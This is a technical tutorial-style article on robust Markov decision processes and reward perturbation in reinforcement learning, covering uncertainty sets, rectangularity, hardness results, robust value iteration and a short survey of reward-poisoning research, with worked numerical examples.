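# Robust Markov decision processes and adversarial reward perturbation in reinforcement learning

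## Markov decision processes and the places where they can be wrong

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for making decisions in sequence, where each decision affects the immediate reward and the next situation. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the model to operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical use was managing inventories. The same model underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program uses numerical rewards to improve its behaviour by trial and error.

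Planning with an MDP requires a model of how the world responds to each action and a measure of how good each outcome is. In practice both are estimates, and they can be wrong by accident or because somebody tampered with them. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set of possible models, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return across that set. Researchers who study reward perturbation ask how far the rewards can move, by error or by attack, before the resulting policy changes or its return falls.

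### The model

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the process to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that the reward and transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at each step, which according to Grand-Clément was the original interpretation in the 1950s.

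A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the entire history and may randomize; the simplest kind, stationary and deterministic, assigns one fixed action to each state. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and its return is that value averaged over the possible starting states. The highest achievable values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation,

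$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected discounted return from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Picking the action with the highest Q-value in every state gives an optimal policy, so acting optimally in an ordinary MDP never requires memory or randomness. Value iteration finds $V^*$ by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side, computing the left-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

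Rewards can also depend on the next state. When the transitions are known, replacing such a reward with its average over next states leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Grand-Clément warns that this replacement does not work in general when the transitions are uncertain.

### A machine that sometimes breaks

A simple Markov decision process describes a machine with two states, working and broken, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. When the machine is working, its owner can run it, which earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1, or maintain it, which earns 0.8 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns 0 for one step and then works again. These numbers are the nominal model, the single best estimate of transitions and rewards.

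If the owner always runs the machine, the value $v$ of the working state satisfies

$$v = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,v + 0.1\times 0.9\,v) = 1 + 0.891\,v,$$

because a broken machine is worth $0.9v$. This gives $v = 1/0.109 = 9.174$. Always maintaining is worth $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. Running is the optimal policy, by a margin of 1.174.

The margin between the Q-values is much narrower. Maintaining once and then running for ever is worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 9.174 = 9.057$, only 0.117 less than running from the start. This difference in long-run value between the best action in a state and another action is called the action gap. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) explain in *Increasing the Action Gap* that the gap is so small because the Q-value of a worse action is the value of making the mistake once and never again. In their example, an agent can eat cake, which is pleasant now and harmful later.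 The Q-value of eating is the value of having one slice and then abstaining, which is higher than the value of eating cake every time. An error in the estimated Q-values no larger than the gap can therefore produce a policy that repeats the mistake for ever.

When the gap between two actions' values is small, an agent can easily choose the wrong one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that each such mistake loses little value. With a large gap, a mistake is less likely but loses more. The total loss then depends on how often the agent repeats the mistake, so calculating it requires counting visits to the state where the mistake occurs.

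### Counting visits

The occupancy measure $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The return is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. Write the expectation at each step as a sum over state-action pairs, then exchange the two sums, which is legitimate because rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The result is

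$$R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\langle \mu^\pi, r\rangle .$$

The return is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. The visits to all pairs add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the machine. Some authors rescale them to add up to 1, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does with its "normalized" frequencies, and bounds from different papers can differ by a factor of $1-\gamma$ for this reason alone.

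Starting from a working machine, the policy of always running has 9.174 discounted visits to "working, run" and 0.826 to "broken". Multiplying these by their rewards of 1 and 0 gives the return of 9.174. Always maintaining has 10 discounted visits to "working, maintain", each with a reward of 0.8, so its return is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The counts also connect the two margins above, since always maintaining gives up 0.117 on each of its 10 discounted visits, for a total of 1.174.

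Which occupancy measures are possible? The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow from everywhere else:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution. Every non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies these constraints belongs to some stationary policy, and dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy's action probabilities. Planning thus becomes a linear program, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints.

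The rewards appear only in the objective and the transitions only in the constraints, so errors in the two have different effects. If running earns 0.9 instead of 1, the return of always running falls by $0.1 \times 9.174$, and the return of always maintaining does not change. If the machine breaks more often than estimated, the visit counts change, and they depend nonlinearly on the transition probabilities. For this reason, Grand-Clément finds occupancy measures central to robust planning with uncertain rewards but of little use when the transitions are uncertain.

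### An imagined adversary and a real one

When transition probabilities are estimated from limited historical records, a policy that does well under the observed averages may do badly under probabilities close to them. Solving the MDP as if the averages were exact does not reveal this risk. Robust planning therefore defines an uncertainty set, the set of transition and reward functions that the planner guards against, and seeks the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set (the max-min problem).

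Researchers often picture this as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an opponent, sometimes called "Nature", picks whichever model in the set gives that policy the lowest return. The opponent is a way to compute the worst case and doesn't have to represent a real adversary.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) treat the opponent as a person. Many learning systems take their rewards from users, through clicks, purchases or the tone of a reply, and users can lie. In the paper's model, an attacker between the environment and the learner watches the learner's current Q-values and changes each reward $r_t$ to $r_t+\delta_t$, where the size of $\delta_t$ is capped. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy. In the running example, a corridor of five states with a goal at the right end, the attacker tries to teach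 the agent to walk into the wall at the left end. The paper also cites the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release in 2016. Tay is a loose fit because those users supplied offensive talk, not doctored numerical rewards, but it shows that people will try to corrupt a system that learns from them.

Reward poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the rewards that a learner sees during training. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case. They define the attacker's total cost $C$ as the sum of the absolute differences between true and altered rewards over all of training. A limit on such a total is usually called the corruption budget.

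Nature always minimizes the return, whereas an attacker with a target policy may not care about the return at all and may be satisfied with changing one action in one state. The two also differ in which rewards count afterwards. Suppose the reward for running the machine drops from 1 to 0.5, and the owner switches to maintenance, which is worth 8. The planning calculation uses the same numbers whether Nature chose the drop or an attacker faked it. If Nature chose it, running the machine is now worth 4.587, so switching is correct. If an attacker faked it, running is still worth 9.174, so switching loses 1.174.

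Many errors are accidental, since human feedback is noisy and rewards are hard to specify. A guarantee that holds against the worst change of a given size also covers accidental changes of that size, though it will often be pessimistic for them.

### Where the change enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. A disturbance can alter the agent's observed state, its observed reward, its intended action, or the environment's true transitions and rewards. Each kind can be random or adversarial. The score is always based on the true environment, so a false reward affects it only by changing what the agent does afterward.

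Robust MDPs address errors in the model of the environment, while reward poisoning corrupts the rewards observed during training. A trained policy does not use the reward function to choose actions, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, excludes reward changes when it discusses robustness after deployment. A system that keeps learning after deployment is still vulnerable to reward poisoning because it is still being trained.

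Perturbed observations at test time are a separate problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) considers a fixed policy in an environment that behaves as expected, but the agent misperceives its state, as when a car with a wrong GPS reading steers into a wall. In a three-state example, the ordinary optimal policy earns nothing once an adversary perturbs the observations, while a policy that acts at random, ignoring what it observes, still earns some reward. Under such an adversary, there may be no single policy that is best in every state. A method that protects against model errors therefore does not guarantee protection against observation errors, or the reverse.

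### Three guarantees

Papers that call a method robust can mean at least three different things by it.

A floor on the return is a number that the return cannot fall below under any allowed perturbation. The best-known example is the robust value, which is a policy's lowest return across all models in the uncertainty set.

Policy stability means that the policy, or the action in a given state, stays the same under any allowed perturbation. For rewards, the natural measure is the stability radius, the largest change, in a stated norm, that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy optimal. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies both policy stability and a bound on the return for policies trained on recorded data that an attacker has partly replaced. It treats the two separately because they have different uses. An engineer who wants a car to brake for pedestrians needs the action in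 that state to stay the same, whatever the average return. *CROP* (2021) makes the same distinction and describes the bound on the return as harder to establish, since one changed action alters every state that follows.

Bounded regret concerns performance during learning. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed policy, and *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that the comparison uses the uncorrupted rewards and transitions. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) consider cases such as click fraud in online advertising and trial patients who do not follow their prescriptions. They want regret to grow gradually with the amount of corruption, which is not guaranteed because an adversary can concentrate its corruption in the first episodes,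 when a standard learner is still exploring, and do lasting damage. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), later results reach bounds of order $\sqrt{T}+C$ over $T$ episodes, where $C$ is the amount of corruption, so the average regret per episode approaches zero as long as $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. Papers measure $C$ differently, with Lykouris and colleagues counting corrupted episodes and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues adding up reward changes.

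None of the three implies another, and the machine example shows most of this. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the reward in the broken state, lowers every policy's return by exactly 10, because each policy's discounted visits total 10. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so always running is still optimal, but its return is now −0.826. A stable ranking therefore does not guarantee a minimum return.

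In the other direction, a lower bound on return does not guarantee a stable policy. An attacker who alters only the training rewards can switch the learner between running and maintaining at will, but cannot push its true return from the working state below 8, because even the worst policy for the nominal machine earns that much.

A program that ignores its data and always maintains the machine has the first two guarantees but fails the third as badly as is possible on this machine. Poisoning cannot change its policy, and its return in the nominal model is always 8. But each fresh start of the machine returns 1.174 less than it would under a policy of always running, so the regret over a million starts is 1.174 million.

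A learner with a total regret of 1,000 over those million starts looks excellent by comparison, but it may still have chosen maintenance in about 850 of them, and the bound does not identify which ones. If there were also a third action that permanently wrecked the machine and earned nothing, the same total regret would allow up to 109 wrecked machines.

Extra assumptions can connect the guarantees. If no true reward differs from its estimate by more than $\varepsilon$, the return of any fixed policy differs from its nominal return by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the discounted visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the machine, reward errors of at most 0.01 change the return of always running by at most 0.1. The bound requires correct transition probabilities and a limit on the reward error, and policy stability doesn't guarantee either.

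## Uncertainty sets and the max-min problem

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, robust planning means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P),$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the uncertainty set and $R(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$. The inner minimum is the robust value of $\pi$. The planner may choose any policy, including one that randomizes or remembers the past. Nature, the imagined opponent, chooses a single $P$ with full knowledge of the policy and keeps it for the whole run. Rewards stay fixed here, because uncertain rewards lead to an easier problem with its own methods.

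Suppose the owner of the machine in the previous section knows only that running it causes a breakdown with some probability $p$ between 0 and 0.3. Always running is worth $1/(0.1+0.09p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.3$, so its robust value is $1/0.127=7.874$. Always maintaining is worth 8 whatever $p$ is. The robust choice is therefore to maintain, even though running earns 1.174 more at the best estimate of $p=0.1$. If the upper limit were 0.2, running would have a robust value of 8.475 and would be the robust choice. The two plans tie at $p\approx0.278$, so maintaining is the robust choice only if the uncertainty set extends past that point.

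A planner who optimizes against estimated transition probabilities should expect lower returns than predicted, because the search favours policies whose returns the estimates exaggerate. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give this "optimizer's curse" as one motive for robust planning. A robust policy earns at least its robust value whenever the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities. If a set built from data contains them with probability 95%, this guarantee holds with at least that probability. It does not ensure that the policy is stable.

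### From interval models to rectangular sets

Satia and Lave posed the problem in 1973, with a separate set of possible transition probabilities for each state-action pair. Later researchers often described such sets by linear inequalities. In the interval models that Givan and colleagues studied in the 1990s, for example, each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. According to Ou and Bi, such sets were computationally demanding and represented statistical error poorly, which made the resulting policies too cautious. In 2005 Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui used sets based on statistical distances and likelihoods, and extended value iteration to the robust problem. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied a weaker condition than separate sets for each state-action pair, named it s-rectangularity, and proved that the problem is intractable for general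 sets.

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa}.$$

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can combine any permitted transition probabilities for one state-action pair with any permitted probabilities for another. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, where each member of $\mathcal P_s$ gives the transition probabilities for all actions in state $s$. Nature still chooses independently in different states, but its choice for one action may limit its choices for other actions in the same state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

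The structure of the uncertainty set depends on how the planner limits estimation error. If each probability may differ from its estimate by up to 0.05, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. A limit on the total error across all actions in a state gives an s-rectangular set. A limit on the total error across the whole model gives neither, because a larger error in one state reduces the error allowed in the others.

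### What Nature gains when states are decoupled

Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one shared unknown probability. Its numbers fit a street vendor who does not know the chance of rain $p$. The vendor starts the day at the beach or in town with equal probability, and only that day's earnings count. At the beach, selling ice cream earns 1 on a dry day and 0 in the rain, and the only alternative loses 1. In town, selling umbrellas earns 1 in the rain and loses 1 on a dry day, and staying at home earns 0.

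If both places have the same weather, the best robust plan is to sell ice cream at the beach and, in town, to toss a fair coin between selling umbrellas and staying at home. The expected earnings are

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever the value of $p$. Rain hurts the vendor at the beach and helps in town, so the umbrellas work as a hedge.

An s-rectangular set gives each place its own chance of rain, so nature can make it rain at the beach and keep the town dry. The most any plan can then guarantee is 0, which the vendor achieves by never selling umbrellas. If the two places actually share their weather, this plan earns $\frac12(1-p)$, which is 0 when rain is certain. The vendor has therefore given up a guaranteed $\frac14$ to guard against a combination that cannot occur.

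Decoupling has a similar effect on models estimated from data. If ten states have independent estimation errors, each with a 5% chance of being as bad as the set allows, the chance that all ten are that bad is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. A planner with a rectangular set still optimizes against that case. The resulting floor on the return is valid, but it can lie far below any likely return.

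The vendor example also shows why a robust plan can depend on the starting point. When the weather is shared and the day is certain to begin in town, staying at home is the only optimal choice there, because the beach no longer offers anything to hedge. If the day is equally likely to begin in either place, tossing the coin is better, so no single policy is optimal in both cases.

### Randomization and memory

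The two rectangular structures differ in what Nature knows when it chooses the probabilities. Ou and Bi, following Le Tallec, explain that an (s,a)-rectangular set in effect lets Nature see the planner's action first. With an s-rectangular set, Nature must commit to probabilities for all the actions in a state before it sees which one the planner takes. This makes Nature weaker, and the planner can benefit by randomizing.

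In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise. The second leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and both states lead back to the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the good state every time would be worth $0.9/(1-0.81)=4.737$.

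If each door has its own unknown probability, both doors lead to the bad state in the worst case, so the robust value of every policy is 0. If the doors share one $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1, always using the same door still guarantees only 0, but choosing a door by a fair coin toss each time guarantees half the maximum, 2.368.

Now suppose $p$ can only be 0 or 1. The planner can toss a coin on the first visit, see where the door leads, and use the right door from then on. This policy guarantees 4.287, far more than any stationary policy can. The advantage disappears once $p=\frac12$ is also possible, because at that value the first outcome doesn't help the planner predict the next one. For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is therefore certain to be good enough only if the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. An (s,a)-rectangular set does not need to be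 convex, because Nature can pick the worst probabilities for each action without considering how often the planner takes it.

For closed and bounded sets, the structures compare as follows.

| Uncertainty set | Is a stationary policy enough? | Must the policy randomize? | Is one policy optimal from every start? | Is the problem tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
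| s-rectangular and convex | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Not always | Sometimes | Yes, among stationary policies | Yes, for the best stationary policy |
| General | Not always | Sometimes | Not always | No, NP-hard |

Tractability requires that nature's problem within a single state be easy to solve, as it is for the usual distances between probability distributions. Even then, the solution may only be approximate. Grand-Clément describes an s-rectangular problem with two states, a discount factor of one half and integer rewards in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. Because this number is irrational, an algorithm that works with fractions can approximate it as closely as needed but cannot compute it exactly.

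### Why general sets are hard

With a general uncertainty set, even finding the robust value of one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

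In the proof, each point of the network becomes a state. There is only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The process starts at one of the points and earns a reward of 1 each time it is there. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the links to keep the process away from the starting point for as long as possible. As usual, the probabilities out of each state must add up to 1, but here the probabilities into each state must also add up to 1.

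With $n$ points, the second rule keeps the average time between visits to the starting point at $n$ steps or fewer. Mixing short gaps with long ones does not help Nature, because under discounting the short gaps add more to the planner's return than the long ones subtract. At best, Nature can make every gap exactly $n$ steps, which gives the planner $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It can do this only by following a round trip that visits every point once. For five points and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.442 if such a trip exists and higher if it does not. A method that could always compute worst cases would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

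The rule about incoming probabilities makes this hard because it links Nature's choices at different states. Without it, Nature could choose the probabilities out of each state independently. Its problem would then be an ordinary MDP with negated rewards, where the actions are the permitted transition probabilities.

Ou and Bi credit the first hardness proofs to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two arbitrary models.

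### Factor models and other coupled sets

Researchers have looked for sets that link the states and still allow efficient planning. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clement build all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors:

$$P(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i.$$

Each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain probability distribution over next states, and the weights $u^i_{sa}$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1. For example, in a medical model, a few uncertain patterns of disease progression could determine how patients move between many states of health. Any uncertainty set fits this form if there is a separate factor for every state-action pair, so the form alone does not make planning easier. Goyal and Grand-Clement also assume r-rectangularity, which means that Nature chooses each factor independently of the others. They prove that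 planning is then efficient and that an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomization.

In their numerical experiments, the policy from the factor model did better than the policy from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal model, and they conclude that factor models are less conservative. However, the later paper *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that when rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, an r-rectangular set has the same worst case as its s-rectangular extension, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. Any advantage in the experiments must therefore come from comparing the factor model with a different s-rectangular set, not from the links between states.

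One can see why from Nature's calculation. If $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from state $s'$, Nature wants to make the expected value of the next state as low as possible:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')=\sum_i u^i_{sa}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s').$$

Because the weights are non-negative, Nature does best by minimizing the inner sum separately for each factor, and the resulting factors are the worst for every state and action at once. Requiring the states to share factors therefore does not restrict Nature, since it would choose the same factors for every state even if it could choose them separately.

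The vendor's weather is also r-rectangular, with a single factor that gives the probabilities of a wet and a dry day. The link did matter in that example, because the vendor's earnings depend on the weather that follows the action. Rain lowers earnings at the beach and raises them in town, so no single forecast is the worst for both.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also ask which convex sets are tractable, meaning that one can find the worst case of any policy by minimizing separately in each state, whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. Only s-rectangular sets qualify. Separate minimization can combine the worst-case probabilities for one state with those for another. For the result to be correct for every reward function, the set must already contain all such combinations, which is the definition of s-rectangularity. Grand-Clément also reports that, among convex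 sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee, for all rewards and discount factors, a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

The theorem rules out one method for some reward functions, so some problems with linked states may still have efficient solutions. Goyal and Grand-Clement note that such solutions exist for the k-rectangular sets of Mannor and colleagues, which apply to finite-horizon problems and let the transition probabilities change at most $k$ times. When no efficient method is available, a planner can replace the set with its s-rectangular extension. The extension contains every model in the original set, so its robust value is still a valid lower bound, though perhaps a loose one.

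### A worst case that changes over time

Transition probabilities can also drift during a run, as when a machine wears out. The planner can model this by letting Nature choose a new $P$ from the set at every step. Grand-Clément shows that if Nature chooses after seeing the current state and action, every closed and bounded set behaves like its (s,a)-rectangular extension. If Nature sees the state but not the action, the set behaves like its s-rectangular extension. In both cases the planner has a stationary optimal policy.

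For (s,a)-rectangular sets and convex s-rectangular sets, Nature therefore gains nothing from being able to change its choice between visits. The two-door game shows that this can fail without convexity. When $p$ was either 0 or 1 and stayed fixed, a planner with memory could guarantee 4.287. If Nature can switch between 0 and 1 before each visit, the first outcome doesn't help the planner predict the next, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.368.

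Links between states can make the difference much larger. Suppose a process with no decisions starts in the first of two rooms and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. At each step it goes to the first room with probability $\lambda$ and to the second with probability $1-\lambda$, regardless of its current room. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fixed $\lambda$, the return is $18\lambda^2-17\lambda+9$, which is never below 4.986. If Nature can change $\lambda$ at each step, it alternates between 0 and 1, so the process changes rooms every time and the return is 0. Giving each room its own fixed $\lambda$ also produces a return of 0, so in this example Nature gains as much from changing $\lambda$ over time as from decoupling the rooms.

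Nature could alternate this way even if it had to choose before seeing the current state, because it could infer that state. In general, Nature must plan under partial information when it moves before seeing the state. Against non-rectangular sets, the planner may need a policy that varies with time. In a four-state example from Grand-Clément, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3, while a time-dependent policy guarantees 0.3125.

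A fixed worst case suits a stable environment that the planner has measured imperfectly, whereas an environment that drifts calls for a worst case that can change over time. Convex rectangular sets give the same robust value in both cases. If a planner uses such a set for a stable environment, the guarantee therefore doesn't reflect anything a policy could learn during the run.

### The link to stochastic games

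Satia and Lave noticed that their problem resembled the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, players with opposite interests act at each step, and their actions together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

An (s,a)-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the players take turns. The planner picks action $a$ in state $s$, which moves the game to an intermediate position $(s,a)$, where Nature picks the transition probabilities. A convex s-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, so the planner may have to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. In both games, rectangularity means that Nature, like the planner, can choose freely at each position.

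Players in a stochastic game have more freedom than the planner and Nature in a robust MDP. Nature may randomize and react to the past, and the planner can see which probabilities Nature chose before. With discounted rewards, this extra freedom makes no difference for these two kinds of set, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. These strategies form an equilibrium, in which the planner's policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for Nature's model $P^*$, and $P^*$ is a worst case for $\pi^*$. The highest return that the planner can guarantee therefore equals the lowest return to which Nature can hold a planner who knows the chosen model, so the outcome is the same whichever side commits first.

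Despite this equality, a policy that is optimal for the worst model can still have a poor robust value. In the game with two doors and a shared $p$ between 0 and 1, Nature's equilibrium choice is $p=\frac12$. Both doors are then equally good, so always taking the first is optimal for that model. But the robust value of this policy is 0, because it earns nothing when $p=0$. Among the stationary policies that are optimal at $p=\frac12$, only the fair coin guarantees 2.368.

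Game theorists have studied undiscounted long-run average rewards since the late 1950s, but their results carry over less easily. For games with simultaneous moves, a central theorem by Mertens and Neyman relies on strategies that use the whole history of play. Nature has no such strategies in a robust MDP with a fixed worst case, so the theorem does not settle the s-rectangular problem. For (s,a)-rectangular sets with finitely many models, Grand-Clément shows directly from results on turn-based games that some stationary deterministic policy is also optimal for the average reward.

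## Computing robust policies when transitions are uncertain

When the uncertainty set is rectangular, the search for the worst-case transition probabilities splits into small separate problems, one for each state or each state-action pair. A planner can therefore use standard MDP algorithms, solving one of these problems wherever the algorithm would normally compute an expected value.

### The robust Bellman operator

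For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator $T$ takes an estimate $v$ of the value of every state and returns a new estimate:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

The minimum over $P_{sa}$ is the inner minimization. For an s-rectangular set, the planner picks a probability $\pi_s(a)$ for each action, and Nature responds to the whole mixture:

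$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'|a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Both operators are contractions, which means that they bring any two estimates closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Under any fixed transition probabilities, the expected next values then differ by at most $d$. The two minima differ by at most $d$ as well. Nature can always use the probabilities that are worst for $w$ against $v$, which gives a result at most $d$ above the minimum for $w$, and the same argument works with $v$ and $w$ exchanged. Discounting shrinks the difference to $\gamma d$, and choosing the best action or mixture cannot widen it. Hence

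$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference in any state.

Therefore, exactly one estimate $v^*$ satisfies $Tv^*=v^*$, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Grand-Clément notes that this argument does not use rectangularity. Without rectangularity, however, $v^*$ is only a lower bound on what the best policy can guarantee.

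### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any estimate of the values and applies $T$ until they converge. In the machine example, if running the machine causes a breakdown with a probability between 0.05 and 0.30, the inner minimization uses 0.30, because a broken machine is worth less than a working one.

If all values start at zero, the first round gives 1 for running and 0.8 for maintaining, so a working machine has value 1 and a broken one has value 0. In the second round, running gives $1+0.9\times0.7\times1=1.63$ and maintaining gives $0.8+0.9\times1=1.7$. Maintaining has the higher value in every later round too, and the values approach 8 for a working machine and 7.2 for a broken one.

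These values also explain the switch at $p=0.278$. A breakdown lowers the state's value by 0.8, so running once earns 0.2 more than maintaining but loses $0.9\times0.8\,p$ in expectation, and these amounts are equal at $p=0.278$. At $p=0.30$ the action gap is only 0.016, but always running has a worst-case return of 7.874, 0.126 below that of maintenance. The lower limit of 0.05 does not affect the decision.

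The planner can stop when one more application of $T$ would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the current estimate is then within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$. For the machine with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the estimate from round 64 is the first to meet this condition. Grand-Clément also shows that the policy computed from such an estimate has a robust value within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. Here that bound is 0.18, which is more than the 0.126 that the owner would lose by always running the machine. For the bound alone to rule out that policy, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.007, although the algorithm had already found the right policy by the second round.

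Robust policy iteration updates a policy instead of value estimates. It computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and stops when no switch helps. Suppose the owner starts with a policy of always running, whose worst-case values are 7.874 for a working machine and 7.087 for a broken one. Maintaining once and then running again would give $0.8+0.9\times7.874=7.887$, which is higher, so the policy changes to maintenance. Under the new policy's values of 8 and 7.2, running gives only 7.984, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations.

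Each evaluation requires solving Nature's MDP, so a round of policy iteration takes much more computation than a round of value iteration. But policy iteration usually needs fewer rounds, and it can finish with an exact answer when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and defined by linear inequalities.

### Finding the worst probabilities

The difficulty of the inner minimization depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose an action leads to four states worth 10, 8, 4 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its expected value under these probabilities is 7.2.

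Suppose each probability can lie anywhere in an interval extending 0.1 either side of its estimate. Nature first gives every state its lowest permitted probability, which uses 0.6 in total. It then distributes the remaining 0.4, starting with the worst state and raising each state's probability to its upper limit before moving to the next worst. The resulting probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which give an expected value of 5.8.

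An *L1 ball* limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability to a radius $\beta$. Probability moved from one state to another counts twice, so Nature can move at most $\beta/2$. It does the most damage by moving this from the best state to the worst. If the best state's probability reaches zero, Nature continues with the next best. With $\beta=0.2$, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 6.2.

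*A Kullback–Leibler ball.* The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal distribution $\bar P$ is $\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln\big(P(s')/\bar P(s')\big)$, and the set contains every $P$ for which this is at most $\kappa$. One can charge Nature a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence instead of imposing the limit directly. For a fixed price, Nature's best choice is proportional to $\bar P(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$, which shifts probability smoothly towards bad states. Substituting it back leaves a problem in one variable, the dual form:

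$$\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')v(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\bar P(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\kappa\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is concave in $\lambda$, so repeatedly halving an interval finds its maximum. For $\kappa=0.02$, the best $\lambda$ is about 17.2, the probabilities are roughly 0.33, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.15, and the expected value is 6.53. By Pinsker's inequality, this ball lies inside the L1 ball of radius $\sqrt{2\kappa}=0.2$, which is why its worst case is milder than the L1 ball's 6.2.

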